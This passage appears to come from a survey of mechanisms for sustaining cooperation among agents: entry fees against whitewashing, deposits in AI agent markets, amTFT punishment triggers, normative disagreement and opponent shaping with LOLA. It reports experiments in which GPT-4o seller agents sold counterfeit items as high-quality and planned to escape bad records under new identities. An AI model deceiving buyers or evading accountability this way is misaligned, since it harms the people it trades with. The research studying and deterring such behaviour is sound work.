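In a large population where mistakes are rare, the smallest probability that deters defection is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), or 58 per cent at α = 0.1. A player that defects gains 1 immediately. If it is still present in the next round, it loses 2 whenever an established player collects dues from it, and 1 whenever it meets a newcomer from whom it could have collected dues itself. At the smallest deterring probability, the expected loss equals the immediate gain.

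A newcomer loses about 1.05 points on average in the first round and later recovers half of that from other newcomers. The net loss is 0.53 out of the 10 points that full cooperation would bring.

Friedman and Resnick then proved that no equilibrium does significantly better, provided that α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare and the population is large enough for mistakes to keep happening. Established players must be sufficiently better off than newcomers to have a reason to keep their identities. The least wasteful way to create this difference is for established players to defect against newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to someone else. Schemes that start newcomers on low stakes waste more, since nobody receives what the newcomers give up. It would be fairer to defect against newcomers only after somebody had defected, but in a large population somebody almost always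 has.

Dues can take forms other than open defection. Friedman and Resnick mention online trades of playing cards in which the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

### What to do with the money

An explicit fee can avoid the waste that dues cause, depending on where the money goes. The table compares four arrangements with α = 0.1 and no mistakes.

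| Arrangement | Average loss to an honest member | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | 0.53 | Established members have to exploit newcomers |
| Burnt fee of 1.11 | 1.11 | Nobody gains what the newcomer pays |
| Fee of 1.11 shared among members | 0 | Members who leave early do not recover it |
| Deposit of 1.11, returned on leaving | 0.11, if tying up money costs 1 per cent a round | Somebody has to judge who defected |

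A slow registration process acts as an entry fee that benefits nobody, because it only uses up the newcomer's time. An operator could instead charge an equally burdensome sum of money and keep it or give it to charity, so that somebody benefits.

If the operator shares out the fees, each member receives 0.11 a round and recovers the full 1.11 over an average stay. A member who leaves after three rounds recovers only 0.33. Some members may stay after losing interest, just to collect their share.

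A deposit costs honest members little, but Friedman and Resnick point out that it needs a central authority to decide when a member forfeits it. That authority may make mistakes. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, calculates the penalty needed to deter cheating in networks where independent providers supply services such as data storage and face imperfect audits. The forfeited deposit plus the discounted loss of reputation must be at least as large as the gain from cheating divided by the amount that cheating raises the probability of failing an audit.

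The calculation is the same as for the shared alarm in the previous section. With that alarm's error rates (5 and 50 per cent) and a gain of 1 point from cheating, the penalty must be at least 2.22. Honest providers then lose 1.1 to false alarms over ten rounds, as much as they would have lost to the burnt fee. Qazi also proves that if audits report only a pass or a fail, no deposit can deter cheating that does not raise the probability of failing.

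### Who the fee keeps out

The calculations so far assume that a fee hurts everyone equally. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which poor players value money a hundred times as much as wealthy ones. With δ = 0.9, a fee has to be at least 111 to deter the wealthy, but the poor would pay at most 10 to join. An operator has to choose between excluding the poor and letting the wealthy whitewash.

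Charging newcomers loses the group more when turnover is high. Under the dues rule, the loss as a share of what full cooperation would earn is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The loss is 0.5 per cent if 1 per cent of players leave each round, and 14 per cent if a quarter leave. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) modelled networks whose users share resources directly, and also found that penalising all newcomers degraded performance significantly only when turnover was high. Owners who start a new AI agent for every task would create high turnover, unless the agents inherited a record from their owner.

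Friedman and Resnick prefer to issue each person only one identifier per setting, such as an auction site. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and signs the new identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Other players can then verify that the identifier is the holder's only one, but nobody can tell who the holder is. Players defect against anyone without such an identifier. This restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, without excluding anyone for being poor.

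The scheme fails if people can borrow other people's real identities. Its designers must also decide how much activity one identifier should cover. A broader identifier makes misconduct harder to escape, but links activities that a person may want to keep separate. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, since an owner can run any number of copies of an agent. The lasting agent identifiers that Hammond and colleagues propose would prevent whitewashing only if they were tied to owners.

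### Tit-for-tat against whitewashers

After Friedman and Resnick's work on which equilibria exist, Feldman and Chuang's 2005 paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined which strategies survive when successful ones spread through a population. Their whitewasher defects in every round and changes identity after each one. Because tit-for-tat cooperates with strangers, the whitewasher earns the maximum payoff every time and takes over. Tit-for-tat still loses if it cooperates with strangers only some of the time, at any percentage above zero.

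Feldman and Chuang show that whitewashers cannot invade if an identity costs more than (T − R)/δ. This threshold is 1.11 with Friedman and Resnick's payoffs and 2.22 with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They also consider a whitewasher that keeps each identity for several rounds. It does best to replace its identity every round if the fee is below T − P, which is 4 with the standard payoffs. Above 4, it does best never to replace its identity, and tit-for-tat can punish it like any other permanent defector. If the fee is between 2.22 and 4, an assessor may therefore still see agents whitewashing, although they earn less than honest members.

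Feldman and Chuang's second model uses public records. In each round, one player can give up some payoff to help another. Discriminating players help anyone with a good record and help strangers with probability p, while whitewashers never help and always appear as strangers. If good and bad records are equally common at the start, the discriminating players can win only if p is below one half. But once the whitewashers have gone, the average payoff is proportional to p, so a group that keeps p low enough to drive them out gives up more than half of what it could earn by always helping strangers. The limit on p is higher if everyone starts with a good record, and whitewashers always win if everyone starts with a bad one.

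### Starting reputations among learning agents

Starting records also affected cooperation in an experiment with learning agents, although the best starting score led to the worst result. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced COOPER, a method in which agents learn how to score one another and how to act on the scores, using only the game's rewards. Ten agents played a game in which a donor could give up 0.3 points so that a partner received 0.5. They shared their scores, which ranged from −1 to 1, over a network in which a few agents had many connections.

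| Starting reputation | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Neutral (0) | 0.726 |
| Worst (−1) | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.48 |
| Best (+1) | 0.38 |

Song and colleagues suggest that scores starting at +1 can only fall, so agents lose the contrast between good and bad partners, whereas a neutral start lets scores move in both directions. They did not test this explanation, and another of their results complicates it. When every agent was connected to every other, the agents learned to lower a partner's score after it cooperated and raise it after it defected. A designer who gives newcomers a high score therefore cannot assume that learning agents will treat it as a sign of good conduct.

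The experiment shows that the score a designer assigns to newcomers can change how much cooperation agents learn. It does not show whether a poor starting reputation deters whitewashing, because the same ten agents stayed throughout and none could rejoin under a new identity.

### Deposits and stakes in markets of AI agents

Some AI agents already operate under identities that are easy to replace. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries where AI agents record their identities and receive feedback. Its registries have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) gives the median cost of submitting a feedback record as 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, another blockchain. At these prices, an owner can abandon an identity and cheaply build up the reputation of its replacement.

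A fixed entry fee is poorly suited to these markets because the temptation to cheat grows with an agent's success. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which a good reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. An agent that handles 100 dollars a round might be able to steal 50, earn 5 by working honestly, and re-enter the market for 10. For honesty to pay as well as theft in the current round, the agent must post a stake of at least 35 dollars, which it forfeits if it steals. If its business grows tenfold but re-entry still costs 10, the necessary stake rises to 440. The prospect of future business reduces these amounts, but the cost of tying up the stake raises them.

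Stakes of this kind bring back the problem of excluding the poor. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed governance system for agent economies, would require a stake of about 3.76 times the value of a high-risk task, or $376 for a task worth $100. Small operators could not afford this, so the proposal lets them pool their stakes. Careful operators in a pool would lose money when its manager admitted careless ones.

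A stake also has to be large enough that someone gains by challenging it. In *Operator*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose that AI agents post a bond that goes to anyone who proves their work wrong. The bond must exceed the cost of checking divided by the probability of an error. If a check costs 10 dollars and one result in ten is wrong, the bond has to be over 100 dollars. If only one in a hundred is wrong, it has to be over 1,000 dollars, so more reliable agents need larger bonds. They argue for the scheme on theoretical grounds and report no experiment.

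Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits in a simulated market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Sellers earned 4 dollars on an honest high-quality item and 6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. In one version of the market, sellers could back a high-quality listing with a deposit of 8 dollars, which they lost if the buyer paid 1 dollar to challenge a false claim. With the deposit at stake, lying paid less than honesty if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims.

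Over five runs of each version, deposits reduced the average number of counterfeit sales from 45.8 to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. The comparison favours deposits because buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. The result also depended on the set-up. In further tests, where sellers could talk to one another and received messages about financial pressure, counterfeit sales without deposits fell to between 7 and 10 a run. Deposits nearly eliminated them under two kinds of pressure, but made little difference in a price war (8.0 compared with 9.8).

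Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. In the market without deposits, 63 per cent of the responses showed an intention to escape a bad record by re-entering under a new identity. The deposit applied to each listing, so sellers could not avoid it by changing identity, but joining the market remained free.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to an entry fee in *Breaking the Secret*. In their scheme for robots and other agents that act in the physical world, each agent pays a deposit on joining, and an agent that reports collusion is rewarded from the deposits of those it exposes. They found that the scheme suppressed collusion in simulated and physical environments, and that the agents performed about as well as a group without collusion. But the system had already verified every agent's identity, so whitewashing was impossible.

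None of these experiments charged an entry fee to agents that could learn to whitewash. A direct test would let agents buy a new identity in any round and compare fees above and below 1/δ. The agents would need to explore enough to discover whitewashing, since they might behave honestly under a low fee only because they had never tried it. Exploration would also make a deposit more expensive, because an agent that defects by accident in 5 per cent of rounds would lose a deposit of 1.11 about once every 20 rounds.

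## Programming a punishment rule around learned policies

The rules described so far assume that every move is clearly either cooperation or defection. In a sequential social dilemma, which plays out over many steps in a simulated world, cooperation and defection are courses of behaviour, and a single move, such as a step to the left, could be part of either. A designer can still use a punishment rule there by training cooperative and punishing policies with reinforcement learning and writing by hand the trigger that switches between them.

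### Measuring what a defection gained

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) of Facebook AI Research built an agent of this kind, using a method they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). They programmed the switch because ordinary self-play, even with a memory of the last round, reliably led to cooperation only when cooperating earned a higher reward in every round.

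The designer first trains two policies by self-play. When each agent's reward is its own score, training produces a selfish policy. When each agent's reward is the sum of both scores, it produces a cooperative one. The finished agent then meets an unfamiliar partner for one long game and begins by cooperating. At each step it does the following:

1. It compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If the two match, it records no gain.
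2. If they differ, it simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of these simulations, called rollouts, start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one. Both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is the estimated gain from departing from cooperation.
3. It adds this gain to a running total, the debit, and keeps cooperating while the debit is below a threshold T.
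4. Once the debit exceeds T, it follows the selfish policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than the debit multiplied by a margin α, which is greater than 1.
5. It then clears the debit and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during the punishment.

Suppose a partner gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in each punished round, and the margin is 1.5. The partner's total loss must then exceed 1.5 × 2 = 3. It loses only 2 in one round but 4 in two, or 3.8 with δ = 0.9, so the agent punishes for two rounds. With a margin of 2, the loss would have to exceed 4, which takes three rounds.

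The margin also has to make up for discounting. The agent calculates the loss from the start of the punishment, one round after the defection, so the partner discounts the whole loss once more when it decides whether to defect. The margin should therefore be at least 1/δ. At δ = 0.6, a margin of 1.5 still gives two rounds of punishment. The partner loses 3.2 as valued when the punishment starts, but only 1.92 as valued at the time of the defection, so defecting leaves it slightly better off. A margin of 1.7 gives three rounds, which leaves the partner worse off if it defects.

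Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a partner who knows exactly how the agent works can do no better than cooperate, provided that permanent selfishness would reduce the partner's payoff by more than its largest possible one-step gain divided by δ. The proof requires exact policies and estimates. It also assumes that all ways of cooperating are interchangeable, so that two agents who have each learned to cooperate will cooperate with each other.

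### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in two games. In Coins, a red and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. In their version of Pong, a player who scores earns 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best together by gently returning the ball forever. They compared amTFT with the two trained policies and with a version of grim trigger that turns selfish permanently after any action the cooperative policy would not have chosen. The table shows average points per game in Coins.

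| Agent | Earns against a copy of itself | Earns against a selfish partner | A cooperative partner earns | A selfish partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

A partner of amTFT earned about twice as much by cooperating as by being selfish. Grim trigger did no better than selfishness, even against a copy of itself. Two routes to a coin can be equally good, but grim trigger treats taking the unexpected one as a defection. amTFT estimates the gain from that choice as zero, so it doesn't punish it. Punishing estimated gains can therefore work in this kind of environment, where punishing unexpected actions is almost useless.

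The evidence from Pong is weaker. Two amTFT agents averaged −2 points, close to the −1 of two cooperators and well above the −7 of two selfish agents. Lerer and Peysakhovich report that amTFT's partner earned 2.5 points more by cooperating than by being selfish, but their full table of pairings shows the partner earning −4 either way.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new, selfish learners against fixed agents in Coins. Learners paired with the always-cooperative agent learned to exploit it. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both agents earned more points than two selfish agents did when paired with each other. This is a harder test than the tournament, because the learner could look for any way to cheat. They could not repeat the experiment in Pong, where training became unstable when the learner gave enough weight to later rewards for punishment to matter.

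### Judging a partner by results

amTFT needs to see what the partner does. In a follow-up, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, replaced this requirement with a test of the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold, and otherwise acts selfishly. The threshold is

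(1 − α) × (reward when both cooperate) + α × (reward when a selfish partner exploits the agent),

where α now stands for leniency. With the standard payoffs of 3 and 0 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85 points a round. For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer replaced the first reward with a low percentile of the totals from simulated cooperative games, so that ordinary bad luck would seldom trigger punishment.

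The method was tested in Fishery, a game in which two agents on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if an agent leaves them alone, they swim across and become worth 3 points to the other agent. Agents using the method kept cooperating with cooperative partners and soon stopped selfish ones from exploiting them fully. In Pong, the method did about as well as amTFT with much less computation.

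Relying on results works badly when rewards are noisy. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed Pong so that a player who conceded a point lost 20 points with 10 per cent probability, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same, but in games of 1,000 steps an agent may not notice for a long time that its partner is scoring. Selfish partners now earned 5.7 points more than cooperative ones against the results-based agent, but 2.5 points less against amTFT, which estimates the expected loss from an action. The results-based agent has the same difficulty as the cartel members in Green and Porter's model, who see only the price.

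A lifetime average also reacts slowly to a change in behaviour. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a partner could exploit the agent for 52 rounds before the average fell below the threshold of 2.85. Mutual defection earns the agent only 1 a round, so the average cannot recover until the partner lets the agent earn more than the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this concession "giving flowers to apologize".

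### Enforcing a learning algorithm

Both methods assume that the designer can train the policies in advance. But an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to keep learning after deployment, and its early behaviour may look uncooperative only because it has not learned much yet. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and Riché therefore propose that agents agree on a learning algorithm, the procedure by which each updates its policy, and enforce its use. A clumsy move does not count as a violation if the agreed algorithm would have produced it.

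In a "learning game", each owner submits a learning algorithm and receives the average reward it earns in the long run. A learning equilibrium, a concept from Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no owner gains by submitting a different algorithm. This is a stricter standard than having two algorithms converge to an equilibrium of the underlying game, because an owner might still gain by submitting a learner that steers its partner towards a different equilibrium.

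Clifton and Riché's construction divides time into blocks. In a cooperative block, each agent spends some steps learning the policy that maximises an agreed measure of joint welfare, and then follows it. If the partner departs from the algorithm at any point, the agent spends the next block learning and then following a policy that keeps the partner's reward as low as possible. After that it returns to cooperation.

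The required block length depends partly on how quickly the environment mixes, meaning how soon average rewards stop depending on where play started. If an agent punishes by overfishing but the partner's catch falls only after 200 steps, a 50-step punishment would do the partner very little harm. The length also depends on how well the agent has learned to punish, because a poor punishment policy leaves the partner with a higher reward than assumed in the design. Clifton and Riché proved that their construction is an equilibrium if estimates improve fast enough and the starting point always stops affecting average rewards eventually. They consider the second assumption unrealistic for real-world agents.

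The proof also assumes that agents can verify each other's algorithms. In their experiments, Clifton and Riché replaced verification with a statistical test. The agent estimates how its partner's policy would have developed under the agreed algorithm, and separately fits a policy to the partner's actual moves. It punishes if the fitted policy explains recent moves significantly better than the estimated one. Pairs of these agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in Coins. When the partner was an ordinary selfish learner, the test detected that it was not following the agreed algorithm, but the learner did not respond to punishment by learning to cooperate. The pair ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and the punishing agent earned very little in Coins. An owner who foresaw this outcome would still have a reason to submit the cooperative algorithm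 instead of the selfish one.

Later theory suggests that agents must observe something about each other for such enforcement to work in general. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, studied algorithms that use only an agent's own past actions and rewards. They proved that for any such algorithm that leads a group to the highest total reward, there is some game in which a member gains by switching to another algorithm. In one well-known algorithm, a member can change a single parameter so that the group maximises a total that counts that member's reward twice. The theorem does not cover Clifton and Riché's agents, which see each other's actions and rewards. The algorithms in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) also rely on observation to detect and punish any departure from the prescribed learning rule.

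### When two fair agents punish each other

Every method above needs a definition of cooperation, and two designers may reasonably choose different ones. Suppose two agents can cooperate in a way that earns them 8 and 3 points, or in a way that earns them 5 each. A designer who wants the highest total will choose the first, and one who cares about equality will choose the second. If the agents' designers choose differently and neither knows the other's choice, each agent may treat the other's attempt to cooperate as defection and punish it.

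*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) calls this problem normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in ordinary Coins or the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the games researchers have mostly used to test punishment, because one cooperative outcome stands out in each.

The experiment used a modified version of Coins. The two players can pick up a shared coin together, which benefits one of them more than the other, and each can also pick up private coins. Taking only shared coins gives the highest total payoff. An agent also trained to dislike inequality expects the player who gains less to take a private coin now and then. The amTFT agents were trained separately for each standard. The scores below run from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result under either standard.

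| | Second player: highest total | Second player: less inequality | Second player: accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player: highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First player: less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First player: accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player aimed for the highest total and the second for less inequality, cooperation almost collapsed. When the standards were swapped, the pair scored 0.92. The difference probably arises because only the player who gains less from shared coins has a reason to take private ones. If that player aims for the highest total, it never does anything that its partner would punish. An assessor who tested the agents in only one pair of roles could therefore miss the problem.

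Agents can also fail to coordinate without hand-written triggers. Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA, a training method in which an agent anticipates how its partner will learn. LOLA agents from separate runs all cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But in a game with two unequal ways to coordinate, agents from different runs settled on different ones and then failed to coordinate with each other.

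As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version of amTFT has a list of acceptable standards. Before punishing, it checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another standard on the list, and if so, it picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as defection. They report that making the second player flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91.

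However, a flexible agent that accepts both standards will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Each designer would therefore like the other's agent to be the flexible one, and if both make their own agents stubborn, cooperation collapses again. Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can avoid this trade-off completely, because an agent that achieves efficient outcomes with partners who hold different norms gives those partners a reason to insist on the norm they prefer.

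The method also has practical limits. The designers must write the list in advance, and the experiment used only two standards. The agents also knew each other's reward functions, which owners may have reasons to misrepresent. The method does not help if the two lists have nothing in common. The most direct solution is for designers to agree on a standard before they deploy their agents, as Clifton and Riché recommend.

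### Punishing without knowing the partner's rewards

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the partner's rewards. The agent predicts its partner's response to each action, then uses its own value estimates to value the result as if it were in the partner's position. It learns a cooperative policy by adding the partner's estimated value to its own, and a punishing policy by subtracting it. The method assumes that both players have the same actions and face a similar game, though their payoffs may differ in size.

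The trigger is simpler than amTFT's. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse off the partner's actions leave it than cooperative actions would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps and then resets the total to zero. The total can never fall below zero, so a partner cannot build up credit through good behaviour to offset a later defection.

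Morri and colleagues paired this agent with learners trained by PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. In a prisoner's dilemma where the best combined reward was 6 a round, two PPO learners together earned 2, while a PPO learner and the switching agent together earned 5.99. The result was the same whether the switching agent had finished training or was still learning. A version of the agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 and its PPO partner earned 3.7, so the threat of punishment mattered.

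Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents can zap each other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14, a PPO learner and the switching agent earned 16, and a PPO learner and the always-cooperative version earned 18. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the always-cooperative one, with no sign of a benefit. Morri and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in this game is dividing the work, which punishment does little to solve.

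In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), the agent punishes its partner more harshly the more often the partner defects, and adjusts how readily it punishes depending on whether defections decline.

### Setting the threshold, margin and punishment

The detection threshold T has to allow for errors that build up over a game. If an agent misjudges the partner's gain by about 0.1 in either direction on each of 400 moves, the total will typically be off by about 2, as much as a defection gains in the prisoner's dilemma. A constant error of only 0.01 in the partner's favour would add up to 4. A designer can pair the agent with cooperative partners from separate training runs, record the debits that appear, and set T above nearly all of them. A partner can then take up to T without punishment, which matters most near the end of a game.

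Better estimates allow a lower threshold. Lerer and Peysakhovich mostly used rollouts because learned value estimates were unreliable for actions that cooperative agents never take, such as picking up the partner's coins. But long rollouts can be too noisy. Stastny and colleagues found that the noise caused false alarms, so they compared immediate rewards instead. This reduces the noise but can miss a defection that benefits the defector only later.

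The margin should be at least 1/δ, and higher if the agent tends to underestimate gains. An agent that detects only half of what its partner takes needs a margin of at least 2/δ. But a higher margin makes every false alarm more harmful. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) describes a more lenient rule, under which an agent ignores deviations that do it little harm, because this can prevent cycles of needless punishment.

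The punishment is usually either a selfish policy or one that minimises the partner's reward. A minimising policy can be used for fewer rounds. In the worked example above, one round is enough if the policy lowers the partner's reward by 4 a round instead of 2. But it can also hurt the punisher badly, as in Clifton and Riché's version of Coins, and it does more damage after a false alarm. A selfish policy is safer where it lowers the partner's reward enough to deter.

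Several signs point to false alarms:

- Two copies of the agent earn less than two purely cooperative agents. In Coins the gap was 5 points (63 compared with 68), and in the noisy version of Pong it was about 3.
- The debit climbs steadily during play with a cooperative partner. A real defection usually makes it jump, while a steady climb suggests a biased estimate.
- Punishments cluster in situations with several equally good actions. Clifton and Riché's agents mistook a different route to the same coin for a defection until they trained the policies to keep their choices more varied.
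- The agent cooperates with partners from its own training run but punishes those of another designer, perhaps in only one of the two roles. This suggests normative disagreement, and raising the threshold would only delay the punishment.

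## Training agents to retaliate and forgive

The agents in the previous section punished because a programmer had written a trigger into them. A designer might prefer agents that learn reciprocity themselves, cooperating with cooperators and retaliating against defectors because doing so increases their reward. Independent learners, which treat their partners as a fixed part of the environment, usually fail to learn reciprocity.

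### Why independent learners defect

An agent's strategy can be described by the probability a that it cooperates after its partner has cooperated and the probability b that it cooperates after its partner has defected. Tit-for-tat has a = 1 and b = 0. Early in training the partner does not yet retaliate, so defecting yields more reward than cooperating, and training lowers both a and b. The agent readily learns to defect after a defection, but it also stops cooperating after cooperation, and its partner does too for the same reason. Once both always defect, an agent that cooperates by chance receives 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing from it later.

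In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent policy-gradient learners that could see the previous round. Each learner received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs the learners averaged −1.98, close to the score for constant mutual defection. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained five pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model from 2024, and all five pairs also ended in mutual defection.

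### When Q-learners cooperate anyway

Q-learners with a memory of one round sometimes do better. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) simulated pairs of them under 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors and learning settings. The payoffs were rescaled so that the temptation is 1, mutual defection is 0 and the reward for mutual cooperation is r (0.5 with the standard payoffs). Grim trigger then deters defection if r + δ − 1 is at least 0, where δ is the discount factor.

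Meeting that condition was not enough for cooperation to emerge. Schaefer's prediction comes from an imaginary population in which some players use grim trigger, the others always defect, and the more successful strategy spreads. Grim trigger takes over only if its share starts above a tipping point, which for the standard payoffs is 69 per cent at δ = 0.55 and 6 per cent at δ = 0.9. Schaefer calculated how strongly such a population moves towards cooperation above this point and towards defection below it. Cooperative strategies began to appear among the Q-learners when the ratio of these two strengths approached a critical value, which depended on δ, the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

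Cooperation rose more steeply around the critical value in games further from the limit of grim trigger's condition. This rise became sharp once r + δ − 1 exceeded about half of its maximum of 1. With the standard payoffs, r + δ − 1 stays below that level for any δ below 1, so any shift to cooperation should be gradual.

Grim trigger helped predict where the agents would cooperate, but Schaefer did not count pairs of grim triggers as cooperative, because they never return to cooperation after a defection. The cooperative pairs mainly used win-stay lose-shift, cooperated unconditionally, or alternated together between cooperation and defection. Unconditional cooperators do not punish, so a high rate of cooperation in these simulations is only partial evidence of reciprocity.

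Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that learners can leave mutual defection if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Take a temptation of 4 instead of 5, with δ = 0.9:

1. Both agents defect. Permanent defection is worth 10, so their estimate for defecting falls towards 10. If they start with an estimate of 15 for cooperating after mutual defection, they eventually try it.
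2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between the two. Defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 19.5 in this pattern.
3. If their initial estimate for cooperating again was between 19.5 and 30, they switch to it and keep cooperating, which is worth 30. They have learned win-stay lose-shift.

The proof also covers small amounts of exploration, but both agents in it share a single table of estimates. Without exploration, they always make the same move after a round in which their moves matched, so neither discovers what it could gain by exploiting the other. Agents with separate tables can make different moves after such a round, so one may discover that gain.

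Critics of experiments with pricing algorithms have suggested that learned cooperation is an artefact of exploration fading out during training. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore kept exploration constant and gave each agent its own Q-table. Pairs of agents never settle permanently then, so they measured how much time the pairs spent in each strategy over 200 million rounds. Cooperative strategies dominated for some payoffs and discount factors, but pairs spent almost no time in grim trigger.

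A pair abandons a strategy when random fluctuations reverse an agent's ranking of its two actions, which is less likely if the difference in value between them is large. With almost no exploration, the smallest difference is P − S when both always defect and δ(R − P) − (T − R) when both use win-stay lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer predicted that win-stay lose-shift would prevail when its smallest difference was larger than that of always defecting. It is never larger with the standard payoffs, but with T = 5, R = 4, P = 0.5 and S = 0, it is larger when δ is above 0.43. This threshold rises to 0.54 if agents pick a random move in 10 per cent of rounds, and to 0.71 at 20 per cent. In the simulations, the prediction scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy, on which always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

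*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) models agents on a network that adjust their exploration to local reputations. Cooperation in this model was most vulnerable at intermediate rates of exploration, so more exploration does not make cooperation harder in every setting.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Reciprocity can benefit an agent by changing what its partner learns, but independent learners do not account for this effect. Opponent shaping includes it in the agent's training. The best-known early method is LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in the paper cited above.

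Let θ₁ be the parameters of the agent's policy, θ₂ those of its partner's, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted rewards. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's parameters and η is the partner's step size, so Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. For a small step, the objective is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed, gives the update

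change in θ₁ = α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary learning update with step size α. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's reward would change if the partner behaved differently, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changing the agent's policy would alter the partner's learning.

This favours tit-for-tat because the partner's incentive to cooperate depends on a − b. Suppose both players currently cooperate about half the time. Cooperating lowers the partner's score by 1.5 points in the current round, but raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round by a − b. The agent's cooperation adds 3.5 points to the partner's score on average. At δ = 0.9, the partner therefore gains from cooperating if 0.9 × 3.5 × (a − b) is more than 1.5, which requires a − b to be above about 0.48. The partner learns to defect if a − b is 0 and to cooperate if it is 1. Because the agent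 benefits when its partner cooperates, the extra term raises a and lowers b.

In the experiments, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for independent learners. When the LOLA pairs had to estimate gradients from sampled games, their rate fell to 66 per cent. The table shows average rewards when the agents could calculate gradients exactly.

| Pair | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
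|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an independent learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and an agent that anticipates LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Either member of an independent pair would gain by switching to LOLA, and anticipating a LOLA partner brought no further advantage. But the second row also shows that the LOLA agent gained more from its partner's cooperation than the partner did.

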